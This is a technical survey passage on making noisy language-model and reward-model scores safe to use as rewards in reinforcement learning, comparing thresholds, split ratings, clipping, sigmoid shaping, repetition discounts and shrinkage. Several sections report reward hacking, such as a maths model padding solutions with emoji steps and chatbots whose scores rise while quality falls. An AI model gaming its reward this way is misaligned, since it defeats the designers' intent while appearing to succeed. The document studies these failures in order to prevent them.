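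The constant $\beta$ ranges from 0 to 1, and the agent relies more on the estimate when $\beta$ is lower. $\tilde V^*$ is the best achievable value once the estimate is part of the reward.

The left-hand sum runs over the states a perfect player ($\pi^*$) would visit. A missed reward makes $h$ too low and increases this sum, but only up to a limit, because $V^* - h$ can't exceed $V^*$ if the estimate is never negative. The right-hand sum runs over the states the agent ($\pi$) visits, and false positives increase it. As the agent learns, it seeks out states with high estimates, so it visits the overrated ones more often and the sum can keep growing. If the estimate is pessimistic everywhere, the right-hand sum is never positive.

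This explains why the two errors can have unequal effects. It doesn't prove that false positives always do more harm, because a larger upper bound on the damage doesn't imply larger damage.

#### The oracle experiments

To separate the two errors from CLIP's other problems, Huang and colleagues replaced CLIP with an "oracle" that reads the agent's true position in Montezuma's Revenge. One version removed $x$% of the correct rewards. Another kept all of them and added a one-off reward of 0.1 at locations covering $x$% of the map. Adding false rewards lowered the agent's final score more than removing correct ones. The comparison is slightly uneven, because $x$% of the map contains many more places than $x$% of the instructions, so the false rewards could outnumber the missing ones.

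A separate experiment covers three rooms of the game. Most of its agents receive an exploration bonus in addition to any rewards for following instructions:

| Rewards | Area under the learning curve | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the environment's | all failed | 0% |
| Correct instruction rewards only | 0.287 | 100% |
| Exploration bonus only | 0.550 | 100% |
| Bonus and correct instruction rewards | 0.608 | 100% |
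| Bonus and small rewards near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Bonus and instruction rewards in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Huang and colleagues treat the agent that receives only the exploration bonus as an extreme case in which the advisor misses everything. Losing all the instruction rewards reduced the area from 0.608 to 0.550, a difference within the margin of error, while small false rewards reduced it to 0.183. Some of those false rewards went to agents that fell off a cliff close to a target.

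In the last row, the agent could collect the reward for a late instruction before carrying out the earlier ones. It kept walking towards the exit door without the key that opens it. Completing every instruction would still have earned the most reward, but the agent took the easier reward instead.

Misses did little harm here only because the exploration bonus could solve the task by itself. In the rows without the bonus, correct instruction rewards raised the success rate from 0% to 100%, so an advisor that missed all of them would have left it at 0%. A strict cut-off is therefore safest when the agent has another way to explore. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their very sparse tasks may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

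### BiMI

Their remedy, BiMI (binary mutual information), changes the reward in three ways. A score above the cut-off earns a fixed amount instead of the raw similarity. The agent earns it once per instruction, and the pointer then moves on. Finally, BiMI pays less for instructions that trigger the reward too often:

$$r = \max\big(\mathbb{1}[s \ge \hat q] - p,\; 0\big)$$

Here $\hat q$ is the cut-off, the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the share of steps in the previous round of play on which the score for that instruction was above the cut-off. If the score for "climb the ladder" is above the cut-off on 60% of steps, whatever the agent is doing, the reward for that instruction falls to 0.4.

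The subtraction comes from mutual information, a measure of how much an observer can learn from the agent's behaviour about which instruction it is following. The original formula subtracts logarithms of probabilities, but Huang and colleagues use a linear version because it is more stable.

The linear version protects poorly against moderately common errors. An instruction that wrongly passes on 5% of steps still earns a reward of 0.95, even though most of its rewards are false if the base rate is 2%. Giving the reward only once protects better, because an agent that stays in an overrated state can't collect it again.

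#### What the cut-off guarantees

Huang and colleagues set $\hat q$ using examples in which the behaviour really does match the instruction. Suppose we have 100 such examples. We sort them by score and put the cut-off near the tenth lowest, so about 90 of them pass. If later successes resemble these examples, about 90% of them will pass too. (The published pseudocode takes the 90th percentile instead of the 10th, which would reject about 90% of true matches. In their tests 95% to 98% of true matches passed, so the pseudocode probably contains a slip.)

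This guarantee limits the number of misses but not the number of false alarms, even though the method was designed to reduce false alarms. It would still hold if CLIP scored every failure higher than every success. In Minigrid, a grid world with simple coloured shapes, the cut-off passed more than 96% of true matches, but about 30% of the pairs it accepted were wrong.

To limit false alarms, a designer needs examples of failure. If the designer sets the cut-off just above the highest score among $n$ failed attempts, a new failure of the same kind passes with probability at most $1/(n+1)$. Keeping that probability to 0.5% takes 199 failures. These examples should come from the agent's own play, because a typical failure in an expert's recordings may look different. The designer would also need to collect new ones as the agent changes.

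The robotics project *VLAW* sets its cut-off for the probability of "yes" at 0.8 and used 40 hand-labelled trajectories, which is a small number for confirming a low false-alarm rate. Even if all 40 had been failures and none had scored above the cut-off, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. This uncertainty matters less for whole attempts by a robot that often succeeds than it would for single steps in a game.

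#### Results in three games

Huang and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, in all three games. The scores below combine success rates on each game's subtasks and aren't comparable between games. DEIR is an exploration bonus that rewards new observations.

| Rewards | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment only (plain PPO) | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
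| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | **19.7** |
| Single-frame scorer | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| … with one-off fixed reward | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| … with full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| … with full BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | **57.7** | 11.0 |
| Multi-frame scorer | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| … with one-off fixed reward | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| … with full BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| … with full BiMI and DEIR | **0.279** | 56.2 | 13.1 |

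Without BiMI, adding either scorer to PPO gave worse results than PPO alone in every game. BiMI had its largest effect in Minigrid, where it tripled the single-frame scorer's result. Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 67% for this scorer, and nearly all of that comes from Minigrid.

Adding the exploration bonus, DEIR, gives a stricter test of whether the advisor contributes anything. In Minigrid, BiMI with DEIR reached 57.7 and 56.2, compared with 55.5 for DEIR alone, which is hardly a difference given the variation between runs. In Montezuma's Revenge, BiMI with DEIR reached 0.267 and 0.279, compared with 0.174 for DEIR alone and 0.176 and 0.178 for DEIR with the original scores. The advisor's scores therefore helped noticeably in Montezuma's Revenge only after BiMI had repaired them.

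In Crafter, the best of the repaired agents (13.1) still scored below plain PPO (16.8) and exploration alone (19.7). False positives can't be the whole explanation, because the instructions were a fixed list of steps towards mining a diamond and contained no advice on what to do when a zombie attacks. The subtraction for frequent rewards made the results worse, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the agent's need to eat and drink repeatedly to stay alive. Frequency alone doesn't show whether a signal is an error in the advisor's scores or a necessary part of the task.

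We also can't tell how much of the improvement came from the cut-off. The original methods already ignored scores below a threshold. BiMI changed how the designer sets the threshold, replaced similarity scores with a fixed reward, stopped repeated rewards and changed the rule for moving the pointer. The experiments separate only the frequency term from the other changes.

### Several cut-offs at once

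A single cut-off discards information when an advisor gives graded ratings. If the cut-off is 7 out of 10, a 7 and a 10 earn the same reward. *ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, May 2026) instead splits each rating into a series of yes/no rewards, one for each level of the scale. The method trains language models to answer questions, with the ratings as the only reward.

Patel and colleagues first measured the noise by having a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rate eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10, repeating every rating 16 times. Kendall's $W$ measures how well the 16 rankings of the eight answers agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The median $W$ was 0.614, while the researchers conjecture that stable training requires 0.9. Noise is only part of the reason for the low value, since the same 7-billion-parameter model wrote all eight answers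 and some of them may have been equally good.

For some prompts the ratings had a standard deviation of about 4.5, close to the largest possible on this scale, which means about half the ratings must be 1 and the other half 10. The rating prompt probably encourages this, because it calls for the lowest score if an answer violates any of five requirements, such as accuracy or safety. When the model is uncertain about a violation, its rating jumps between the two ends of the scale instead of varying by a point or so.

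#### How the method works

For a rating $r_i$ and each level $k$ from 1 to 10, the program records whether the answer reaches that level:

$$r_i^{(k)} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_i \ge k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An answer rated 8 gets eight ones and two zeros. Adding them up returns the original 8, so splitting the rating has no effect by itself. The effect comes from standardizing each level within the group before adding:

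$$\hat A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k \, \frac{r_i^{(k)} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the share of the group that reaches level $k$, $\sigma_k$ is the corresponding standard deviation and $w_k$ is a weight. A level contributes nothing if every answer reaches it or none does. The program then normalizes the sums over the whole training batch.

With all weights equal to 1, this corrects a fault of GRPO, which can give a larger advantage for a small difference in ratings than for a large one. For example, GRPO gives the 8 in the group 7, 7, 7, 8 an advantage of 1.73 and the 10 in the group 1, 4, 7, 10 an advantage of 1.34. With split ratings, the 8 still gets 1.73, because the answers in its group differ at only one level, but the 10 gets 9.93, because it beats at least one other answer at nine levels. If the two groups are in one batch, the final normalization divides both advantages by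 the same number, so the 10 keeps the larger one.

Patel and colleagues argue that splitting also stops one wrong rating from spoiling a whole group. Take the ratings 7, 7, 8, 8 and suppose a mistaken violation turns one of the 8s into a 1:

| Rating | GRPO, no error | GRPO, one error | Split, no error | Split, one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −1 | 0.45 | −1 | 2.89 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 5.20 |
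| 8, misread as 1 | 1 | −1.71 | 1 | −10.97 |

With GRPO, the error inflates the standard deviation, which shrinks the gap between the remaining 8 and the 7s from 2 to 0.36. With split ratings, the gap stays close to 2, at 2.31, but the misread answer gets a very large penalty. Under both methods, the penalty is about 4.75 times the gap between a 7 and an 8.

The weights can reduce it. One version gives more weight to levels that about half the group reaches and to higher levels. Another version also reduces the weight of levels below the group's median rating:

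$$w_k = \sqrt{k}\left(0.1 + 4\mu_k(1-\mu_k)\, e^{-\max(M-k,\,0)/2}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the median. In the example, the misread answer fails levels 2 to 7, which the rest of the group reaches. Most of these levels are below the median of 7 and have small weights, so the penalty falls from 4.75 to about 2 times the gap. The small weights also reduce the penalty for real failures.

#### What it achieved

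Patel and colleagues trained two models on top of GRPO and on top of MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean instead of its standard deviation. The table gives results in per cent for the baseline and for split ratings with the median-based weights:

| Model and baseline | Factual grounding | Win rate on AlpacaEval | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 19.0 → 20.0 | 56.9 → 58.1 | 64.8 → 66.1 |
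| Qwen2.5 7B, MaxRL | 14.2 → 16.3 | 53.2 → 57.2 | 66.1 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, GRPO | 12.2 → 13.0 | 55.3 → 56.4 | 65.2 → 65.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, MaxRL | 11.7 → 13.3 | 55.3 → 56.0 | 64.3 → 66.4 |

Most of the changes are improvements, but they are small, and the results have no error bars. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a single win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, and three of the four gains in that column are smaller. The same weights also had no consistent advantage over equal weights. On Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO, equal weights gave a higher AlpacaEval win rate (59.3%) and slightly lower results on the other two tests.

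Patel and colleagues also compared splitting with a baseline that rates each answer repeatedly and uses the most common rating as the reward. They collected up to 32 ratings per answer and trained Qwen2.5 7B with MaxRL. The baseline's win rate peaked at 54.6% with 16 ratings. Splitting reached 57.2% with one rating per answer and 59.8% with 32, and it added no measurable training time.

They take this as evidence that splitting keeps the noise contained. But if noise were the baseline's main problem, using 16 ratings per answer should have improved it by more than 1.4 points. Splitting also changes the relative size of the updates, which probably explains some of its advantage. A baseline that subtracts the group's mean and divides by a batch-wide standard deviation would test this, since it, like splitting, lets large differences count for more.

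For an agent that also has an environment reward, the levels could be useful without standardizing scores within groups. A designer could have the advisor rate the same messages several times, check which levels the repeated ratings agree on, and give a fixed reward for reaching each one. If the advisor reliably separates a 3 from a 7 but not a 7 from an 8, the agent would get a reward for reaching 5 and nothing extra for reaching 8.

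## Caps on scores and discounts for repetition

A threshold removes scores that are too low to trust, but it lets through a score that is far too high. If ordinary messages score between 1 and 4 and the reward model gives one odd message a 40, an agent that can produce this message at will has little reason to do anything else. Clipping replaces any score beyond a limit by the limit itself:

$$\text{clip}(s, a, b) = \max(a, \min(s, b))$$

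With an upper limit of 5, the 40 becomes a 5. A hard clip like this makes all scores above the limit equal. Smooth functions flatten gradually instead, and the usual choices are the hyperbolic tangent and the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-s})$:

| Score | Clipped to ±1 | tanh | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | −0.96 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
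| 4 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.98 |

Smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid preserve the order of scores, so a 4 still ranks above a 2, although tanh shrinks the gap between them to 0.04. Near zero, the sigmoid rises a quarter as fast as tanh, so switching from tanh to the sigmoid cuts the advisor's influence to a quarter for scores in that range unless the designer also changes the coefficient. The sigmoid also turns a score of 0 into 0.5, which favours long games if the agent receives it at every step.

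### Where the limit comes from

A designer can pick a limit by hand, compute it from the scores, or measure scores against a reference. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared such choices by training a small chatbot, Gemma2-2B, with PPO. Their reward model agreed with the preferences in its test data about 70% of the time. When they used its raw scores, the scores kept rising while the responses got worse, a failure known as reward hacking. The table shows how often another language model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the trained chatbot's responses to those of the chatbot before reinforcement learning, with an adjustment for length:

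| Treatment of the score | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Standardized with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to the running mean ± one standard deviation | 0.0% |
| Min-max scaled with a running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the difference from reference responses | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because its limits moved with the chatbot's scores. If the running mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, the cap is 3. Once the average response scores 3, the cap is about 4, and the chatbot can gain by raising its scores again. In a separate test with fixed ceilings, lowering the ceiling reduced the reward hacking. Moving limits can't be the whole explanation, though, because the minimum and maximum in min-max scaling also move, and that method worked for one pass through the data. It deteriorated in a second pass, while the sigmoid method kept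 a high win rate.

The sigmoid method takes the reward model's score for the new response, subtracts its score for a reference response that the original chatbot wrote to the same prompt, and applies the sigmoid. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new response is better. One reference response worked about as well as ten, but leaving out the subtraction worked much worse. Without it, if the chatbot's scores start around 3 instead of 0, for example, the sigmoid's slope is only 18% of its maximum, so early improvements add little to the reward.

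Fu and colleagues also found that the reward model's probabilities tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 0.8, a gap of 1.4 in Bradley-Terry scores, and became much less reliable above that. This suggests that a designer can choose a cap for an advisor's reward model by sending some of the highest-scoring messages back to the advisor and setting the cap where the model's scores start to disagree with the advisor's judgments. This check does not detect the advisor's own errors.

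Some scores need a lower limit instead. *LongR* (2026), a method for training language models to reason over long documents, uses a reward that normally can't exceed 1 but can fall without limit. Clipping it at −1 raised the overall result on a long-document test from 36.2% to 37.0%. All five subsets improved, but by at most about one point, so the gains could easily be due to chance.

### Clipping before or after standardizing

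The order of the two operations matters because an extreme score inflates the standard deviation. Take the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40:

| Raw score | Standardized, then clipped at 1 | Clipped at 5, then standardized |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.60 | −1.41 |
| 2 | −0.53 | −0.71 |
| 3 | −0.47 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.40 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 1 | 1.41 |

In the middle column, normalizing before clipping lets the score of 40 compress the other four into a range of 0.2. Clipping then lowers the average from zero to −0.2, which gives the agent a small incentive to end its episodes early. Clipping first leaves the ordinary scores a range of 2.1 and an average of zero.

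A cap of 5 applied before standardizing is in the reward model's own units, so the designer has to set it again after every retraining. It also doesn't limit the final value. For example, the scores 1, 1, 1 and 5 all pass a cap of 5, and standardizing then turns the 5 into 1.73. To limit both the raw scores and the final values, a designer can clip before and after standardizing.

Standardizing within a group can also undo a smooth cap. Suppose four responses score 4.0, 4.2, 4.4 and 4.6. The sigmoid squeezes these scores into the range from 0.982 to 0.990, where the differences hardly matter. GRPO then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives −1.43, −0.35, 0.53 and 1.25. Standardizing the raw scores would have given similar values of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

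This may partly explain why the sigmoid helped less with GRPO. On Llama 3.1 8B, it slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The final win rate was about 62%, compared with 52% for raw scores. On Qwen3-4B, raw scores did slightly better (84% against 81%). Fu and colleagues offer another, compatible explanation. PPO trains a network to predict the return, and large rewards make its predictions unstable. GRPO has no such network, so a cap helps it less.

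### Caps compress noisy scores

A cap cuts off upward errors and leaves downward errors alone. A noisy score near the cap is therefore too low on average. With a cap of 1 and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the averages are:

| True score | Average after clipping | Gap to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 1.5 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
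| 2 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Without noise, the cap would not change the true scores of 0.5 and 1. With noise, the gap between their average capped scores shrinks from 0.5 to 0.34. The cap also lowers the average more when the advisor's scores are less consistent. If its scores for another behaviour with a true score of 1 had a standard deviation of only 0.1, they would average 0.96 instead of 0.80, so the agent would prefer the behaviour that the advisor scores more consistently.

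Repeating the query doesn't help if the program clips each answer before averaging, because the average of many clipped answers is still 0.80. Averaging four answers first and then clipping gives 0.90 and 0.50, a gap of 0.40. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) makes the same point in a proof about the penalty that keeps a language model near its starting point. Clipping that penalty changes the objective, so the error can remain however much data the designer collects.

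The cap also removes some of the noise. For true scores of 0.5 and 1, it reduces the standard deviation of the difference between two single scores from 0.71 to 0.52, or by about a quarter. The average difference shrinks by about a third, so the cap makes the two only slightly harder to tell apart.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the task. In *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the agent's reward comes from a second network that learns alongside it and is unreliable at first. Clipping one version of this reward let the agent discover about 23 more skills in one task and raised accuracy by 1 to 1.5% in another, but had almost no effect in a third. Clipping a logarithmic version lowered accuracy in that third task by about 3.5%.

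### A cap per step leaves the total open

A cap of 1 per step still allows a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99. Fu and colleagues prove that rewards between −1 and 1 keep the standard deviation of the return at or below $1/(1-\gamma)$. This bound is loose for a game with a reward at every step. The looseness matters less for their chatbots, which receive the reward model's score once, at the end of a response.

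In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) show that a language model can exploit bounded scores when it receives one at every step. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on maths problems with a reward for correct answers plus a score for each step of the solution. The model learned to add pointless steps, some only a single word or an emoji. The scoring model gave these steps low scores, such as 0.12 or 0.20, but every positive score added to the total, and one solution reached a return of 146. Accuracy was lower than with the reward for correct answers alone.

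Gao and colleagues' first remedy subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and caps the result at zero, $\min(s-\eta,\,0)$. With $\eta = 0.9$, a step that scores 0.98 earns 0 and an emoji that scores 0.12 earns −0.78, so extra steps can't raise the total. For a game agent, though, a reward that is never positive would again favour dying early. Their second remedy rewards the difference between the scores of adjacent steps. The intermediate scores then cancel, much as in potential-based shaping, so the undiscounted total stays between −1 and 1 regardless of the solution's length. They report that both remedies stabilized training.

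*Stop Summation* (2025) replaces the sum of the step scores with their minimum, so a solution gets the score of its worst step. Extra steps can't raise the minimum, and it stays within the range of a single score. But noise lowers the minimum on average, and it does so more for longer solutions, even when every step is fine. If ten steps are equally good and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the lowest score is on average 0.77 below the true one. With twenty steps, it is 0.93 below.

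The most direct limit is a cap on the whole episode. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) already noted that a designer might need to cap the total reward instead of the reward per step. It also warned that no cap stops a cleaning robot from closing its eyes so that it sees no dirt. Another option is to reward each message only once, as BiMI does for instructions. Suppose that in one game an agent finds a hidden door (3 points) and tries a locked door 100 times (0.4 points each):

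| Rule | Hidden door | Locked door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3 | 40 | 43 |
| At most 1 per step | 1 | 40 | 41 |
| At most 5 per episode | up to 3 | up to 5 | 5 |
| Each message once | 3 | 0.4 | 3.4 |

The cap per step reduces the reward for the discovery but not for the repetition. The cap per episode limits the total reward, but repetition can use it all up. After thirteen attempts at the locked door have earned the 5 points, finding a hidden door earns nothing. Rewarding each message only once avoids both problems. *Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games* (2018) uses this kind of bonus, rewarding each new observation once per episode. Such a bonus works badly when the agent has good reason to repeat an action.

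### Motif's discount for repeated messages

Motif reduces the reward for a repeated message instead of abolishing it. A message that passes the cut-off earns its standardized score divided by a power of the number of times it has appeared in the current episode:

$$r = \frac{s}{n^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta = 3$$

The first appearance earns the full score, the second an eighth of it and the third a twenty-seventh. (The count has to include the current appearance, or the first would divide by zero.) Older exploration bonuses shrink more slowly. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) mentions $1/n$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$ as earlier choices. The exponent decides how much an agent can earn by repeating a message with a score of 1:

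| Exponent | 10 appearances | 100 appearances | 1,000 appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1/2 | 5.0 | 18.6 | 61.8 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

With exponent 0 the total reward grows in proportion to the count, and with exponent 1 it grows like a logarithm, without limit. With exponent 3 it never exceeds 1.202 times the first reward, so all the repetitions together add at most about a fifth. The locked door from the previous table would earn 0.48 points in total. The discount also limits the effect of the reward model's mistakes: a message overrated by 2 points can add at most 2.4 undeserved points per game.

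Klissarov and colleagues varied the exponent in the task of maximizing the game score. Performance was similar over a wide range of values but broke down at 0. The language model favoured messages about armour and weapons, which are useful in NetHack, but in this version of the task the agent had no actions for using them. The agent got stuck in endless loops, trying to do things it couldn't. The model's judgments were reasonable for a game with more actions, rather than noisy, so standardizing or clipping individual scores wouldn't have broken the loop.

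Zheng and colleagues found the same dependence with a different score. Their word-similarity method did nearly as well as ONI when it used the cubic discount, but had a success rate of zero on all three tasks without it. So the discount accounts for much of these agents' success, but it isn't enough by itself. When Klissarov and colleagues gave every message a score of 1 instead of the advisor's score, the agents made no meaningful progress towards the Oracle.

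The discount should apply only to positive scores. Dividing a penalty by $n^3$ would reduce the penalty for the third attack on a pet to a twenty-seventh of the penalty for the first. Motif mostly avoids this because its cut-off is the median score, which removes nearly all negative scores as long as the median is close to the mean.

#### When counting stops working

Counting only helps when situations repeat exactly. NetHack's messages are short and often identical, but "$ - 3 gold pieces" and "$ - 4 gold pieces" count as different messages, so an agent can collect the full reward for each amount. With camera images, hardly any two observations are the same, so nearly every count stays at 1 and the discount has almost no effect. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022) found that three well-known exploration methods fail without such a count, and argues that relying on it limits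 them in complex and noisy environments. Bonuses based on similarity can replace exact counts, but according to *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), they first need a varied enough memory of the episode.

A discounted reward also depends on history. The same message in the same place earns 1 or 0.001 depending on what happened earlier in the game, and an agent that sees only the current screen can't predict which. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) points out that only the counts make such a reward change, so the reward would follow a fixed rule for an agent that also observes them. Zheng and colleagues' agents have a recurrent network, which could keep a rough record of what has already happened. Klissarov and colleagues want the reward to depend on history, because a reward based only on the current message can't express that something is worth doing only once.

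A discount for repetition also reduces the reward for actions that are worth repeating. "You descend the stairs" is among the messages that Motif's reward model rates highest, and reaching the fourth dungeon level takes three descents. If the same message appears each time, the third descent earns less than 4% of what the first did, although it is at least as useful. In some tasks, the environment's reward of 50 for arriving makes up for this, but an agent with only the advisor's reward doesn't receive it. A smaller exponent would help. With an exponent of 1, the third descent earns a third as much as the first. The designer could also reset the counts when the agent reaches a new level, but not when it returns to an old one. Resetting them on every return would let the agent collect the full reward indefinitely by walking up and down the same stairs.

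## Estimating variance and shrinking doubtful scores

A cap treats two scores of 8 alike, even if the advisor would give one message an 8 every time and the other anything from 3 to 10. A designer who knows how much each score varies can give the doubtful ones less weight. It is hard to estimate how doubtful a score is, because the spread of repeated answers leaves out any error they all share.

### What repetition leaves in

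Suppose the advisor's answers to a fixed prompt vary with a standard deviation of 1, and each wording of the prompt shifts a message's score by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.8. Variances of independent errors add up, so the average over $m$ wordings with $n$ answers each has the variance

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{0.8^2}{m} + \frac{1^2}{mn}$$

| Queries | Sampling error | Wording error | Total error |
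|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1 answer | 1 | 0.8 | 1.28 |
| 1 wording, 16 answers | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| 4 wordings, 4 answers each | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| 16 wordings, 1 answer each | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.32 |

The last three rows each use 16 queries. Repeating one prompt forever would still leave an error of 0.8, and the designer wouldn't notice, because the average of the answers would settle steadily on the wrong value. An error shared by every wording, such as a bias toward long messages, would remain in all four rows.

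*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that three wordings are too few to measure the wording error. If the errors are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from three wordings runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it.

The size of the wording error also differs from one advisor to another. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), prompting strategy by itself explained 1.2% of the variance in scores, while the particular combination of strategy and judge explained 5.6%. In *AgentJudgeBench*, replacing a structured grading form with a one-sentence instruction lowered one judge's agreement with the correct labels by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points. With a different judge grading a different model, the size of the effect changed, and its direction also changed on hard queries.

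As with the Brazilian essay grades, scores in *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, varied more between judge models than between repeated runs of one judge. The standard deviation was 0.100 to 0.221 between three judges and 0.043 to 0.054 over ten runs of one, so the variance between judges was roughly 5 to 17 times as large.

### Repeated answers, token probabilities and panels

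The simplest estimator asks the model to score the same response several times. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) requests eight scores for each response in a single call and averages them. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the mean of five sampled scores agreed better with human scores than the median, the majority vote, or the score the model gives when it always picks the most probable word.

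Five answers are enough for a decent average, but the standard deviation estimated from them is typically off by about 35%. If the noise is similar for all messages, a designer can pool them by asking twice about each of 200 messages, averaging the squared differences and halving the result to get the variance. This takes 400 queries and gives the standard deviation to within about 5%. But it gives one figure for all the messages, so it can't show which of them are doubtful.

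Token probabilities need only one query. For a yes/no question, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities $q(v)$ of all the tokens that amount to a yes or a no:

$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{\sum_{v \in \text{yes}} q(v)}{\sum_{v \in \text{yes}} q(v) + \sum_{v \in \text{no}} q(v)}$$

If a model gives one of two verdicts the probability $p$, a sampled verdict has variance $p(1-p)$. The spread of a rating can also be calculated from the model's probabilities, without repeated queries. If a model gives a 6 the probability 0.2, a 7 the probability 0.5 and an 8 the probability 0.3, the mean is 7.1 and the standard deviation is 0.7. The designer needs access to these probabilities, and a commercial interface may report only the 20 most likely tokens.

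The method works badly for models that reason in writing before they answer. After reasoning, RRC's reward models put nearly all the probability on one verdict, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that reasoning often concentrates the probabilities of ratings in a similar way. The model may still reach a different conclusion if it reasons again, and the probabilities from one attempt don't include that variation.

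A panel of different models picks up errors that are specific to one model. Its members also make many of the same mistakes, though. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $\rho$, then $k$ judges are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have predicted fewer than one such item in the whole test. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models were worth 3.51 judges, and that holds for their unanimous verdicts as well.

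The formula also applies to the 16 repeats of one prompt. Answers to the same prompt share its wording error, which makes up 39% of their variance, so their correlation is 0.39 and the 16 answers are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more repeats can never raise the equivalent number above 2.6.

An agent that plays millions of steps gets its scores from a reward model, so the designer may want to know how uncertain that model is. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), the most common method is to train an ensemble of reward models from different random starting points and take the variance of their scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues that this takes far too much computation when each reward model is a large language model. That objection hardly applies to Motif, whose reward model is a small network.

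| Estimator | Cost | Errors it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers | $n$ queries per score | Wording, and the model's fixed biases |
| Token probabilities | 1 query per score | The same, and differences between lines of reasoning |
| Several wordings | $m$ queries per score, and writing the prompts | The model's fixed biases |
| Panel of models | $k$ queries per score | Biases the models share |
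| Ensemble of reward models | $k$ training runs, no new queries | Anything wrong with the advisor's labels |

### Shrinking towards the mean or subtracting a margin

Take a score $s$ with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, from a set with mean $\mu$ whose true values have standard deviation $\tau$. The two usual corrections are

$$s_{\text{shrunk}} = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(s-\mu) \qquad\qquad s_{\text{lower}} = s - k\sigma$$

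With $\mu = 5$, $\tau = 1$ and $k = 1$, three made-up messages get:

| Score | Noise $\sigma$ | Shrunk | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 5.6 | 6 |
| 7 | 0.5 | **6.6** | **6.5** |
| 2 | 2 | 4.4 | 0 |

Both corrections rank the reliable 7 above the doubtful 8, but they move the doubtful 2 in opposite directions. Shrinkage raises it, on the assumption that the message is probably closer to average than its score suggests, while the lower bound lowers it in case the message is even worse.

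#### Shrinkage

Statisticians have used this kind of shrinkage for decades. *PEBS* (2026) applies the same shrinkage weight to individual human raters, so the estimate for a rater with few ratings depends more on the group's ratings. The justification for shrinkage goes back to a 1956 result, described in *Shrinking the Variance* (2025). With three or more quantities to estimate from one noisy observation each, pulling all the estimates towards a common point gives a smaller expected total squared error than using the unadjusted observations.

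The top scores need shrinking most. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with picking the best option in an experiment, explains that the option with the highest observed average tends to be one whose noise was large and positive. A reinforcement learning agent makes this kind of selection continually, since it moves towards whatever scores highest.

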